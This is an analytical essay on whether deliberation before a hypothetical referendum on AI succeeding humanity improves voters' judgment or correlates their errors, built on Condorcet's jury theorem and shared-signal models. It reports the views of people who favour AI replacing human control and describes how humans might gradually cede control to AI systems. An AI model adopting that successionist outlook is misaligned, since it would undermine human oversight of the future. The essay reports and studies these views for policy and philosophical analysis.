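# Whether Public Deliberation Before a Vote on AI Succession Improves Judgment or Correlates Errors

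## The vote, the right answer and the two claims about deliberation

Public deliberation is discussion in which people exchange and weigh reasons and evidence before making a decision. Many political theorists recommend it before important votes because they think people who have heard the arguments will choose better. A common worry is that discussion also makes people's opinions more alike, so that a mistake only a few voters would have made spreads to most of them. Both effects could occur before any referendum, but they matter most when voters could not reverse the decision. Few decisions would be harder to reverse than a vote to let artificial intelligence replace humanity as the power that shapes the future.

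### The proposition and its supporters

Suppose a country, or all countries together, held a yes-or-no vote on one statement: "AI systems should succeed humanity as the beings that control the future." The side with more votes wins. AI succession here means that AI systems take over control of the future from humanity, whether or not any humans survive. After a "no", the question could return to the ballot in ten years, but voters probably could not reverse a "yes" once it was carried out, because they would no longer be in control.

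No government appears to have scheduled a vote on AI succession. The proposals now before legislators are bans on superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to outcompete humanity and beyond any human's control. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* cites a British bill that Alex Sobel MP introduced in September 2026 and American legislation that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced. In November 2026 the CBS interviewer Anderson Cooper did raise the public's lack of a say, telling Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that "nobody has voted on this". Amodei agreed that he was uncomfortable with a few companies making the decisions. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) discussed the exchange and argued against voting on technology at all, on the grounds that fear tends to outweigh everything else and most people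 cannot imagine much beyond what already exists.

A "yes" campaign would already have supporters. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes "Worthy Successor", an invitation-only symposium held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe and that humanity may not be its best carrier. He asked whether people shouldn't let AI spread consciousness if it could do so much further than humans. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and one researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he could accept humans not surviving at all. Faggella had held an earlier Worthy Successor event in San Francisco. According to a June 2025 WIRED report, reposted by the Center for Genetics and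 Society, he defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly have it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself".

The view is older than these meetings. According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Since 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon has promoted effective accelerationism, a movement whose members want advanced AI as fast as possible, even if it harms humanity.

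How many people hold the view is unclear. Vox calls it highly influential. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, writes from San Francisco that it does not seem popular or common, though she has overheard people defend it. Both can be true, since a small group can have disproportionate influence. "No" would probably start well ahead among the general public. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that Americans do not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable, citing a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 people. The imagined ballot asks a different question, so the poll suggests only which way the public would lean.

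A real ballot would be hard to word, because a "yes" could come from someone indifferent to human survival or from someone who wants humans looked after. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, separates "true successionism", in which AIs kill humans or override their interests, from "handoverism", in which humans put AIs in charge because those AIs would serve human interests better than human rulers do. He thinks true successionism is very bad and handoverism is plausible. Some of his examples fall short of succession. If a constitutional amendment let an AI run for president, for instance, voters could remove it at the next election. His most far-reaching version, in which people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, meets the definition of succession because humans would no longer control the future, even if they lived well.

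Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes AI succession from a future in which people merge with machines or copy their minds into computers, and these transformed people run the world. Many technologists who reject AI succession still hope for this future. Torres thinks biological humanity would die out in that case too. But the beings in control would be descendants of a kind, and the proposition on the ballot does not cover them.

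A "no" vote would not settle the matter in practice either. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's personal views, describes how human control could end without anyone choosing it. If companies that run on AI alone outperform companies that keep humans involved, managers and owners have a strong incentive to give up control, and humans gradually lose their primacy across the economy. The company itself opposes this outcome. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* commits it to never building superintelligence if the alternative is surrendering human control, and adds that society must answer the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

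### Two standards for a right result

To ask whether deliberation improves a vote, one needs some idea of what a good result would be. There are two candidates.

On one standard, there is a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. The usual comparison is a court case, where the jury's verdict does not change whether the defendant committed the crime. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the reliance on such facts the central philosophical commitment of the mathematics that follows. In the case of succession, the correct answer would depend partly on facts, such as whether the AI systems have experiences at all and what would become of the humans who remained. Most people will grant that these questions have answers, even if nobody knows them at the time of the vote. The correct answer would also depend on how much the flourishing of AI systems counts against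 the loss of human control, and many people will deny that this question has a correct answer. The Vox article takes roughly this view, arguing that value is always value to someone and that there is no cosmic vantage point from which to assign it.

Someone who denies that there is an independent answer can still ask whether voters chose what they themselves would want on full consideration. A person's full-consideration attitude is the view they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. By this standard, the vote is right if everyone voting on their full-consideration attitudes would have produced the same result. Suppose a voter says "yes" only because she believes that the AI systems are conscious and happy. If they feel nothing, and she would have voted "no" had she known, she has made a mistake by her own standards, even if there is no independent fact about which answer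 is better.

Nobody can observe a full-consideration attitude, but researchers can estimate it, for instance by comparing well-informed people with otherwise similar people who know less. These estimates are open to dispute. Estimates of the independent answer are even more disputable, because there has been no earlier vote on succession to check anyone's record against.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

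In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority. It applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Competence is the probability that a single voter picks the correct option, and majority accuracy is the probability that the majority does. Independence means that, given which option is correct, whether one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is.

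Condorcet's theorem applies when voters are independent and all have the same competence, which must be above one half. Majority accuracy then rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and it approaches 1.

Voters of this kind behave like tosses of a coin with a slight bias toward the truth. One toss is a poor guide, but over many tosses the share that lands on the true side settles close to the coin's probability of landing that way, so any probability above one half gives a majority for the truth. If each voter is right with probability 0.55, a majority of three voters is right with probability 0.575, barely better than one voter, and a majority of 101 is right with probability about 0.84. With 1,001 voters, the expected number of correct votes is about 551, and the standard deviation (the typical distance from that number) is about 16. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer votes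 are correct, which is more than three standard deviations below the expected number, so it is right with probability about 0.999.

The same arithmetic makes a majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right with probability 0.45, the majority of 1,001 is right less than once in a thousand times, and adding voters lowers the chance further. This gives the complaint in Townhall a precise meaning. If fear and lack of imagination push the average voter's chance of being right about the future below one half, a large electorate is less likely to be right than a single citizen drawn at random. But if they only lower that chance from 0.60 to 0.52, a large independent electorate is still almost certain to be right.

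Competence also has to exceed one half whichever answer is correct. A voter who would reject succession whatever the evidence fails this condition, because he is certain to be wrong if "yes" is correct. An electorate of such voters gets the right result only if "no" is correct, and its vote doesn't depend on the evidence. Committed successionists fail in the same way if "no" is correct. A lopsided opinion poll is therefore not, on its own, a sign of competence. Neither is a change of opinion after discussion, unless people would have moved the other way had the evidence pointed the other way.

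The theorem also applies under the standard of full-consideration attitudes, though with less force when people's considered views differ. Suppose that, on full consideration, 601 of 1,001 voters would oppose succession and 400 would favour it, and that each voter has a 0.55 probability of voting in line with that considered view. "No" is then the right result, but the 400 who would favour succession vote "no" only by mistake. On average, "no" gets about 511 votes, and its probability of winning is only about 0.74. The same error rate would hardly matter if all the voters had the same considered view.

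No real electorate meets Condorcet's conditions exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as untenable the conclusion that huge groups become infallible, chiefly because voters share evidence, concepts and other influences. When voters' errors are correlated, adding more voters improves the group's accuracy less than it would if their votes were independent, like coin tosses.

### Three things that people call deliberation

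A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually a random sample, who study a question through briefings, experts and moderated discussion. Examples include citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls, which survey the group before and after it deliberates. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity, independent of governments and the leading AI companies, to slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. The members of such a body may learn a great deal, but in a referendum they are a tiny part of the electorate. Other voters can learn the members' conclusions from the news or an official leaflet, but they have not taken part in the discussion that produced them.

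Consultations run by AI companies give the public less power than a binding vote. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project once convened around 1,000 Americans to help revise the "constitution" of principles for Anthropic's model Claude. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that the company alone decides what to do with the answers, and that such exercises ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. A binding vote on succession would avoid both objections, but it would also make the quality of people's judgment matter far more.

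Structured discussion across the whole electorate is more ambitious. Before polling day, all voters, or as many as will come, meet in small moderated groups, read balanced material and question experts. Because the people who deliberate also vote, any effect of discussion on their judgment directly affects the vote. The drawback is that millions of people may read the same briefing and hear the same few experts.

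An ordinary referendum campaign consists of advertising, speeches, news coverage and talk among friends. Campaigners select facts that help them win. Friends tend to agree already and to avoid subjects on which they disagree. Most of this activity involves little weighing of reasons, so it should be classed as campaigning and casual talk, although commentators sometimes call it a national deliberation.

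Evidence about one of these arrangements does not transfer easily to another. If a few hundred volunteers learn a lot in a weekend with trained moderators, that does not show that a country learns much from six weeks of television debates. Similarly, moderated discussion among strangers may not have the same effect as ordinary conversation, even if ordinary conversation makes friends more alike.

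### The two claims

The claim in favour of deliberation is that it raises competence. This means that, whichever answer is correct, a voter who has deliberated is more likely to choose it than the same voter would have been without deliberating.

The rival claim is that deliberation correlates voters' errors. Given which answer is correct, this dependence can be measured as the probability that two voters are both wrong minus the product of their separate probabilities of being wrong. The difference is zero for independent voters, and the claim is that deliberation makes it larger. A secret ballot keeps one person's vote from influencing another's, but it does not stop the arguments both people heard from influencing both votes.

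Both claims can be true of the same people. Suppose that two voters each have competence 0.55 and err independently, so that both are wrong about 20 per cent of the time. Deliberation then raises each voter's competence to 0.60. If their errors remained independent, both would now be wrong 16 per cent of the time. But suppose discussion has also made their judgments more alike, so that both are wrong 30 per cent of the time and both are right 50 per cent of the time, up from about 30. Each voter is then a better judge than before, even though they are wrong together more often. They also disagree in only a fifth of cases, down from about half, which matters because a majority can outvote a mistake only when some voters do not share it.

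## How shared error limits the accuracy of a large majority

Two people can agree most of the time without tending to make the same mistakes. If two independent voters are each right 90 per cent of the time, they agree 82 per cent of the time, nearly always because both are right. If they are each right only 60 per cent of the time, they agree 52 per cent of the time and are both wrong 16 per cent of the time. If two voters with the same 60 per cent accuracy agree 60 per cent of the time, both are wrong 20 per cent of the time, so their errors are correlated even though they agree less often than the first pair. A rise in agreement after public discussion is therefore weak evidence of correlated error, because agreement also rises when people learn.

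### Can voters follow the same leader and stay independent?

The philosopher John Rawls thought votes were clearly not independent, because public discussion influences everyone. Jeremy Waldron disagreed, arguing that independence fails only when one voter picks an option just because another voter did, which is different from being persuaded by an argument. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, rejects both positions. Even if we know that two voters follow the same opinion leader, such as a politician or a newspaper, we still don't know whether one voter being right changes the chance that the other is right.

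Estlund shows with an example that voters can defer to a leader and still be independent of each other. The leader is right 80 per cent of the time. Two voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, and each agrees with the leader in 60 per cent of cases, which is more often than they would by chance. Estlund chooses the remaining probabilities so that both voters are right 36 per cent of the time, which is 0.6 times 0.6, as independence requires.

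The deference has to be discerning. Estlund imagines someone who votes with the *New York Times* editorials seven times out of ten and trusts himself to know when to reject their advice. If he chooses his three disagreements no better than at random, his deference is blind, and blind deference violates independence except in special cases, such as a leader who is never wrong. If the leader has competence 0.7, a voter who blindly follows seven times out of ten has competence 0.58. To remain independent of the leader's other followers, he would have to choose his disagreements well enough to reach 0.7. By Estlund's count, 10,000 voters divided among 20 leaders are equivalent to at least 9,980 independent voters if the followers are this discerning, and perhaps as few as 20 if they are not.

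It is hard to see how a real electorate would meet the condition. In Estlund's example, the two voters disagree with each other unusually often when the leader is right and never disagree when the leader is wrong. He admits he can hardly imagine what would produce such offsetting patterns. He therefore offers another example in which, he says, the voters are independent when the leader is right, when the leader is wrong, and overall. His figures contradict this. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right half the time, so independent voters would both be right 25 per cent of the time, but his figures give 23.75 per cent.

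The discrepancy is small but must exist. If voters are more likely to be right when the leader is right, learning that one voter is right is evidence that the leader is right, which makes it more likely that another voter is right too. Only a tendency to disagree can cancel this effect. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, discuss the same idea from a later book by Estlund and call such cancellation possible but exceedingly rare, especially with many voters. They also reply to Waldron that a persuasive speech heard by many voters is a common cause of their votes, even if no vote influences another.

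### A model with one shared signal

A simple model shows how much a shared source can reduce a majority's accuracy. A shared source is anything that influences many voters at once, such as a fact, an argument, a person, a text or an AI system. In the model, the source's recommendation, called the shared signal, is right with probability *q*. Each voter follows the signal with probability *c*. Otherwise the voter judges alone and is right with probability *p*, independently of everyone else. Each voter's overall competence is therefore *cq* + (1 − *c*)*p*. The model is based on one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability.

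If the signal is wrong, everyone who follows it votes wrongly, so only the other voters can cast correct votes. Those correct votes should make up a share (1 − *c*)*p* of the electorate, and with millions of voters the actual share will be very close to that. The majority is therefore right only if (1 − *c*)*p* is above one half, so *c* must be below 1 − 1/(2*p*). This limit is about 0.09 for *p* = 0.55, 0.17 for *p* = 0.6, and 0.29 for *p* = 0.7. Even if people who judged alone were never wrong, the majority would be wrong whenever more than half the voters followed a wrong signal.

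The table uses a signal that is right with probability 0.7. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p*, *c* or *q* for a vote on AI succession.

| *p* | *c* | Each voter's competence | Share voting correctly if the signal is right | Share voting correctly if the signal is wrong | Accuracy of a very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.54 | near 1 |
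| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.805 | 0.455 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.36 | near 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.505 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.7 |

Suppose the top row describes an electorate before deliberation and the row below it describes the same electorate afterwards. Voters now judge better on their own, but they also rely more on a common source. Each voter's chance of being right has risen from 0.61 to 0.70, while the majority's accuracy has fallen from nearly 1 to 0.7. Before deliberation, the voters who judged for themselves could outvote the others when the source was wrong. Afterwards, too many voters follow the source for that to happen, so the majority is right only when the source is right.

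The dependence that limits the majority's accuracy is barely noticeable when voters are compared two at a time. After deliberation, two voters are both wrong about 11.6 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent if they were independent. The correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together, is only about 0.12. Yet a panel of eleven voters drawn at random from this electorate would reach the right majority decision with probability about 0.81, which is better than the whole electorate does. This is because a small panel sometimes reaches a correct majority by luck despite a wrong signal, which practically never happens in an electorate of millions.

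This harm can occur even when every voter reasons correctly. In *Are good leaders truly good?*, Cato and Inoue (2022) consider voters who know how reliable an opinion leader is. If the leader is right more often than a voter's own information, the voter should follow the leader whenever the two conflict. Everyone then votes with the leader, so the majority is right only as often as the leader is. If each voter alone is right 55 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.55) and the leader is right 80 per cent of the time, following the leader makes each voter 25 percentage points more accurate, but a large electorate that would have been almost always right is now wrong one time in five. If the leader is less reliable than the voters, they ignore him and the jury theorem applies as usual.

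Cato and Inoue find much the same when voters follow a leader only some of the time, and follow more accurate leaders more often. With *p* again at 0.55, a large electorate can outvote a leader who is right 60 per cent of the time and whom voters follow with probability 0.05, but not one who is right 80 per cent of the time and whom they follow with probability 0.20. Cato and Inoue conclude that good leaders can harm a democracy that relies on majorities to find the truth, though this holds only when the voters would have done well without the leader.

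The bottom two rows of the table describe voters who are right only 40 per cent of the time when they judge alone. A large electorate of such voters is almost certain to be wrong if it mostly ignores the shared signal. The same rise in *c* as before, from 0.1 to 0.35, increases majority accuracy from near 0 to 0.7, because a correct signal now sways enough voters to produce a correct majority. So whether a stronger shared influence helps or harms accuracy depends on how well people judge without it.

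### Correlated committees and supermajority rules

Other work on correlated votes models the correlations without specifying their causes. According to Kaniovski, Ladha proved in 1992 that both of Condorcet's conclusions hold if the average of the positive correlations between voters stays below an upper bound. The condition is only sufficient, so a jury that doesn't meet it may still do well. Kaniovski (2008) shows that enlarging a jury with positively correlated votes can make it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate beyond it. He also finds a family of probability distributions in which correlation has no effect on the jury's accuracy. A correlation coefficient alone is therefore not enough to determine how much accuracy a majority has lost.

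*Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) models jurors who learn over time while a consensus forms among them. The model assumes that competence strengthens consensus and that consensus lowers competence. With the baseline settings, juries of three or five end up worse than one person who learns alone, and only juries of seven or more can end up better. Kaniovski and Zaigraev also cite a 2024 model by Mulligan in which an opinion leader makes voters both more competent and more dependent. In that model, unlimited influence is never best.

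Kaniovski and Zaigraev warn that their model suits committees better than electorates. It includes dependence only between pairs of jurors, and the correlation it allows shrinks towards zero as the group grows. They attribute this limit mainly to treating all jurors alike. But the shared-signal model also treats all voters alike, and its correlation stays at 0.12 however many voters there are, because one signal influences many of them at once.

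Extending the committee model's equation to other voting rules, including supermajority rules, gives a quota of correct votes at which correlation makes no difference. For *n* jurors with competence *p*, this quota is 1 + (*n* − 1)*p*, or 61 votes for 101 jurors with competence 0.6. Positive correlation lowers the chance of reaching a smaller quota and raises the chance of reaching a larger one, because it makes both large correct majorities and large wrong majorities more common. But the quota unaffected by correlation is not necessarily a good one. These jurors have only about an even chance of producing 61 correct votes, whereas independent jurors would produce a correct simple majority about 98 per cent of the time.

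Suppose the 101 vote on succession and "yes" needs two thirds, or 68 votes. If "yes" is correct, the right result requires 68 correct votes, which is above 61, so correlation helps. If "no" is correct, 34 correct votes are enough to block the proposal, which is below 61, so correlation hurts. In both cases, correlation makes "yes" more likely to pass. A two-thirds rule makes a mistaken "yes" much rarer than a simple majority does, but correlation weakens that protection.

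In the shared-signal model, with *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.35, 54.5 per cent of a large electorate that has deliberated votes "yes" when the signal wrongly favours succession, and 80.5 per cent does when the signal rightly favours it. A two-thirds rule therefore blocks the mistake and lets the correct "yes" through. If the signal wrongly favours "no", the proposal fails under both a simple majority and a two-thirds rule, so the higher threshold does no additional harm in that case.

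The two-thirds rule can block a correct decision. In the electorate before deliberation, a correct "yes" could win at most 64 per cent, so the rule would always reject it, while a simple majority rule would almost always adopt it. The two-thirds rule can also fail to stop a mistaken "yes". If *c* rose to 0.6 with *p* still at 0.7, a wrong signal would give "yes" 72 per cent of the vote. The case for a supermajority is strongest if a mistaken "yes" is permanent and a mistaken "no" only delays the change. Even then, a large margin may show only that most voters relied on the same source.

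### When the common evidence misleads

Dietrich and Spiekermann revise the jury theorem to account for common causes. They imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and keeps them from talking to one another. The advisers still read the same figures and use the same theories. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most competent advisers will be wrong, and consulting more advisers will not help. Causes unrelated to the evidence, such as weather that gives everyone a headache, could also correlate their errors.

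The revised theorem requires votes to be independent only once all their common causes and the correct answer are fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the causes and the answer together the "problem". For the advisers, it includes the published figures, the standard theories and the weather. Once the problem is fixed, one adviser's mistake no longer helps predict another's, and the independence assumption is much easier to defend.

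Competence then has to be specific to the problem as well. A problem is easy if each voter is more likely than not to be right about it, and difficult if each is more likely to be wrong. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with each voter right with probability 0.99, and half are difficult, with a probability of 0.49. Across all problems, a single voter is right with probability 0.74, but a very large majority is right only half the time, because it gets the difficult problems wrong. To rule out such cases, the theorem assumes that competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls below it by that amount.

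Larger groups are then at least as accurate as smaller ones, but they never become infallible unless every problem is easy. Their accuracy approaches the probability that the problem is easy, plus half the probability that voters are exactly as good as a coin toss. If 80 per cent of the advisers' problems are easy and the rest difficult, no number of advisers can raise the majority's accuracy above 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia states the limit informally, saying that a group cannot do better than the available facts allow. It adds that even all the available evidence may not settle the truth, so perfect reasoning from it can still lead to the wrong answer. This could easily be true of the question of whether AI systems have experiences.

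Dietrich and Spiekermann think their theorem resolves the old dilemma that deliberation makes voters more competent but less independent. In the revised theorem, deliberation is one of the common causes that make up the problem, so it cannot threaten independence. It helps if it makes voters more competent on the problems they face and turns some difficult problems into easy ones.

The same dilemma arises in the shared-signal example. Before deliberation, competence was 0.64 when the signal was right and 0.54 when it was wrong, so the problem was always easy. Deliberation raised the first figure to 0.805 but lowered the second to 0.455. Average competence rose, but the problem became difficult whenever the signal was wrong, which breaks the theorem's competence assumption, as the economists' half-and-half case does. Evidence that deliberators are better informed on average is therefore not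 enough to show that a large majority of them would choose better. One would also have to know how well they choose when their shared evidence is misleading.

### Does deliberation matter only through what voters share?

These results suggest that much of the worry about correlated errors may be irrelevant, because voters share sources long before any organised deliberation begins. They learn the same concepts at school and read the same news. In an electorate of millions, their private errors cancel, and the part of their judgment that they share decides the vote. Deliberation therefore matters mainly by changing which option that shared judgment favours.

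The premise about shared sources is hard to dispute, but the claim that private errors cancel needs more care. With *p* = 0.4, private judgments do average out, but to a 60 per cent vote for the wrong option. If most people err in the same direction on one question, their errors probably have a common cause, such as a fear of unfamiliar technology. Dietrich and Spiekermann would count that fear as part of the problem. If all such causes count as shared, the argument is right that only the shared part decides a very large vote.

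But the shared part then includes how heavily voters rely on the signal and how well they judge without it, as well as the signal's direction. Deliberation can change both the reliance and the judgment. Take the electorate with *p* = 0.7, *c* = 0.35 and *q* = 0.7, whose majority is right with probability 0.7. Raising *q*, the signal's reliability, to 0.8 raises majority accuracy to 0.8. Raising *p* to 0.8 instead raises majority accuracy to nearly 1, because the voters who judge for themselves can then outvote those who follow a wrong signal. Reducing *c* to 0.25 has the same effect. In the original example, deliberation did not change the signal's reliability, so the loss of accuracy came entirely from the increase in *c*.

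The majority's accuracy also depends on the number of separate sources. Suppose the voters who follow a signal divide evenly between two sources that err independently, each right with probability 0.7. Each voter's competence is still 0.7, but the majority is now wrong only when both sources are wrong, so its accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.91. Two sources that rely on the same evidence would not produce this gain.

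The argument is closest to true when people judge poorly on their own. If *p* is 0.52, a wrong signal makes the majority wrong once about 4 per cent of voters follow it. In almost any electorate, at least that many voters would follow a shared signal before deliberation began. Small improvements in private judgment would then make no difference, and accuracy would depend almost entirely on whether the signal was right. People may well judge AI succession this poorly on their own, but nobody can check. Estlund defends the theorem against the charge that opinion leaders invalidate it, and thinks the more serious problem is that it is hard to know whether voters' average competence exceeds one half.

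Real effects would also be less abrupt than these because voters differ in competence and in how closely they follow each of many sources. A slight change in *c* would not usually lower a majority's accuracy from near certainty to 0.7. Discussion can also pool evidence scattered among individuals, which may make the shared signal more reliable.

### A vote that happens once

A majority accuracy of 0.7 is an average over many votes. A country that decided a hundred unrelated questions this way would get about seventy of them right. It could also tolerate its mistakes if it could notice them and vote again. If it voted on the same question eleven times, with a new independent signal each time, and adopted the answer that won most often, it would be right with probability about 0.92.

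A single vote on succession depends on one draw of the shared signal. Adding ten million voters would average out private errors further, but they would all be exposed to the same signal, so the chance that it misled them would still be 0.3. A "yes" would also end the series of votes, so there would be no further draws.

Repeating the vote after each "no" makes a mistaken "yes" more likely. Suppose "no" is the correct answer, a simple majority decides, and voters reconsider the question every ten years with a new shared signal that is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one mistaken "yes" is 0.3 after one vote, 0.51 after two and about 0.66 after three. Because later votes cannot undo a "yes", the errors accumulate instead of averaging out.

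Requiring "yes" to win two votes in a row, ten years apart, would guard against a mistaken "yes". For any one pair of votes, the chance of adopting one would fall from 0.3 to 0.09, but the chance of adopting a correct "yes" would also fall, from 0.7 to 0.49. These figures assume that the signal at the second vote is independent of the signal at the first. If voters still relied on the same evidence and the same experts ten years later, the second vote would probably repeat any mistake made in the first.

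## When pooling evidence before a vote helps and when it misleads

The shared-signal model treats the signal's reliability as fixed, but voters can raise it by telling one another what they know. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024) model this exchange in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*. They find that it usually makes a majority more accurate and identify the conditions under which it makes a majority less accurate.

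### Sources, sharing and absorbing

In their model, a group chooses between two options, "yes" and "no", each equally likely to be correct. A source is anything that bears on the choice, such as a fact, an argument, an intuition or a personal experience. Each source supplies one piece of evidence, represented by a number. Positive numbers support "yes", negative numbers support "no", and numbers further from zero give stronger support. The numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred on +1 if "yes" is correct and on −1 if "no" is correct. A source therefore supports the correct option more often than not, but it can mislead. Given the correct answer, the sources err independently.

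Each voter starts with a random selection of the sources. She adds up their numbers and votes for the option the total favours, or abstains if she has no evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that a rational person would do this under the model's assumptions, so nobody in the model errs through bad reasoning.

Deliberation then happens in two steps. Each voter shares each of her sources with some probability, and each voter who lacks a shared source absorbs it with some probability. Sharing means putting the evidence into words, and absorbing means understanding it and taking it into account. Either can fail unintentionally, and a statistic may pass between people more easily than a complex argument. Voters never forget a source, and in the basic model they cannot discover new ones. Afterwards everyone adds up their evidence again and votes.

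### Three ways a vote wastes evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the problem with three sources and three voters, whom we can call Ann, Ben and Carla. Suppose source A has the value +1, source B −0.5 and source C −2. The total is −1.5, so the evidence favours "no". Ann knows only A, Ben knows A and B, and Carla knows only C. Their totals are +1, +0.5 and −2, so "yes" wins by two votes to one.

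The vote goes against the evidence for two reasons. Source A affects two votes while the others affect one each, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call overcounting widespread evidence. Carla has much stronger evidence than Ann or Ben but still has only one vote, which they call neglecting evidential inequality. If Ann learns about source B, and Ben and Carla learn all the evidence, their totals become +0.5, −1.5 and −1.5, and "no" wins.

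Voters can also miss what their evidence shows when combined. Dietrich and Spiekermann adapt an example from Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga in which a group wants to accept a political candidate only if she is a moderate, within 10 points of the centre on a left-right scale. One voter's information puts her 20 points to the left, and another's puts her 20 points to the right. Each voter alone would reject her, but their information together suggests that she is near the centre. Similarly, in a vote on AI succession, one voter may know that an AI system reports having feelings, while another knows that its developers trained it to say so. Only someone who knows both facts can see that the report is weak evidence of feelings.

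Discussion cannot make this last problem worse if nobody forgets anything and no new sources turn up. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that under these conditions, if some voters lack a combination of sources after the discussion, some voters also lacked it before. In their simulations, inequality between voters also rarely grows. But overcounting can grow, because discussion may spread one source much further than the rest.

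### How accurate can a fully informed voter be?

Even all the evidence together can mislead. In the model, the total from *S* sources has an average size of *S* and a standard deviation of σ√*S*, so its average is √*S*/σ standard deviations from zero. The total therefore points the right way with probability Φ(√*S*/σ), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

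Dietrich and Spiekermann use σ = 2 in their examples. The best attainable accuracy is then about 0.69 with one source, 0.76 with two, and 0.87 with five. Reaching 0.95 takes 11 sources, and reaching 0.99 takes 22. Doubling σ, the noise in each source, lowers this limit as much as losing three quarters of the sources.

These figures hold only if the sources are independent. A more general version of the model allows their errors to be correlated. If the correlation between any two sources is one half, the limit for five sources is only 0.74, and no number of such sources can do better than two independent ones. If a hundred expert reports on whether AI systems have experiences all apply the same theory of consciousness, they may be worth little more than one or two.

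### What the jury theorems promise

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove one jury theorem for a group that votes without talking and another for a group that deliberates. In both, the majority can never be more accurate than someone who knew every source, and it is less accurate than that person if there is any source that nobody is certain to know.

Without discussion, the theorem guarantees that a growing group will approach the limit if every voter knows each source with a probability above 2^(−1/*S*), which is about 0.87 for five sources. The threshold is this high because a voter who knows each source with probability 0.87 has about a one-half chance (0.87^5) of knowing all five. Above that threshold, more than half the voters know all five sources, and they outvote everyone else.

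Discussion makes the requirement much weaker, because people who missed a source the first time get another chance to learn it. For five sources, the probability of missing a source at first multiplied by the probability of failing to absorb it later must be below about 0.13. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, each voter has only a 0.2 probability of starting with a given source but a 0.85 probability of absorbing it once it is shared. The product is 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.12, so a growing group approaches the limit of 0.87. The theorem also assumes that new members keep contributing as the group grows.

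Both requirements are sufficient but not necessary, and a large electorate can do well without meeting either. Suppose each of five sources reaches the same small share of voters, so that hardly anyone has more than one. The majority then sides with the option that more sources favour, regardless of how strong those sources are. With σ = 2, it is right about 83 per cent of the time, four percentage points below the limit. Discussion can help much more when one source is far better known than the others. The majority then follows that source and is right 69 per cent of the time, so full pooling could add 18 percentage points.

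Discussion helps less when there is little evidence to share. If only two sources exist and they are equally widespread, a very large electorate reaches the limit of 76 per cent accuracy without any discussion. When the sources conflict, the votes of people who know only one cancel out, and those who know both decide the result. If one source is much better known, the majority is right 69 per cent of the time without discussion, so discussion can add at most seven points. If only one source exists, discussion adds nothing to the majority's accuracy, because everyone who knows the source already votes the same way.

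These calculations assume that people without evidence abstain and that every argument has some value. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a referendum. Dietrich and Spiekermann's general model also includes noise, meaning influences unrelated to the correct answer, such as the weather that gives the economic advisers headaches in their example. Suppose every voter knows the only genuine source, and discussion then gives them all the same four worthless arguments, which seem just as strong. Each voter's accuracy falls from 0.69 to 0.59, and so does the majority's, because all voters now weigh the same source and arguments and vote the same way. If each voter had kept a different worthless argument private, those arguments would have cancelled out and the majority's accuracy would have stayed at 0.69. Scarce evidence therefore limits the benefits of discussion more than the harm, because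 people can produce any number of weak arguments about a question that nobody can yet answer.

Discussion might still help if people learned whom to trust. *Voting, Deliberation and Truth* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2016) presents a model, inspired by the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a group votes repeatedly without receiving new evidence. Between votes, members get better at judging how reliable the others are and weight their opinions accordingly. The group reaches a consensus and can do better than a simple vote under some conditions. But the model assumes this improvement in judging reliability. Jurors can notice who remembers the testimony correctly, but it is less clear how voters would learn which of their neighbours is a reliable judge of machine consciousness.

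### Four harmful forms of discussion

To see when discussion helps, Dietrich and Spiekermann ran simulations, mostly of nine voters with five sources and σ = 2, repeating each scenario a million times. Discussion made the majority more accurate in every scenario where everyone shared a good deal of evidence and all sources were equally easy to share and absorb. Outside those conditions, they found four situations in which discussion can lower accuracy, always by making the group overcount some of its evidence.

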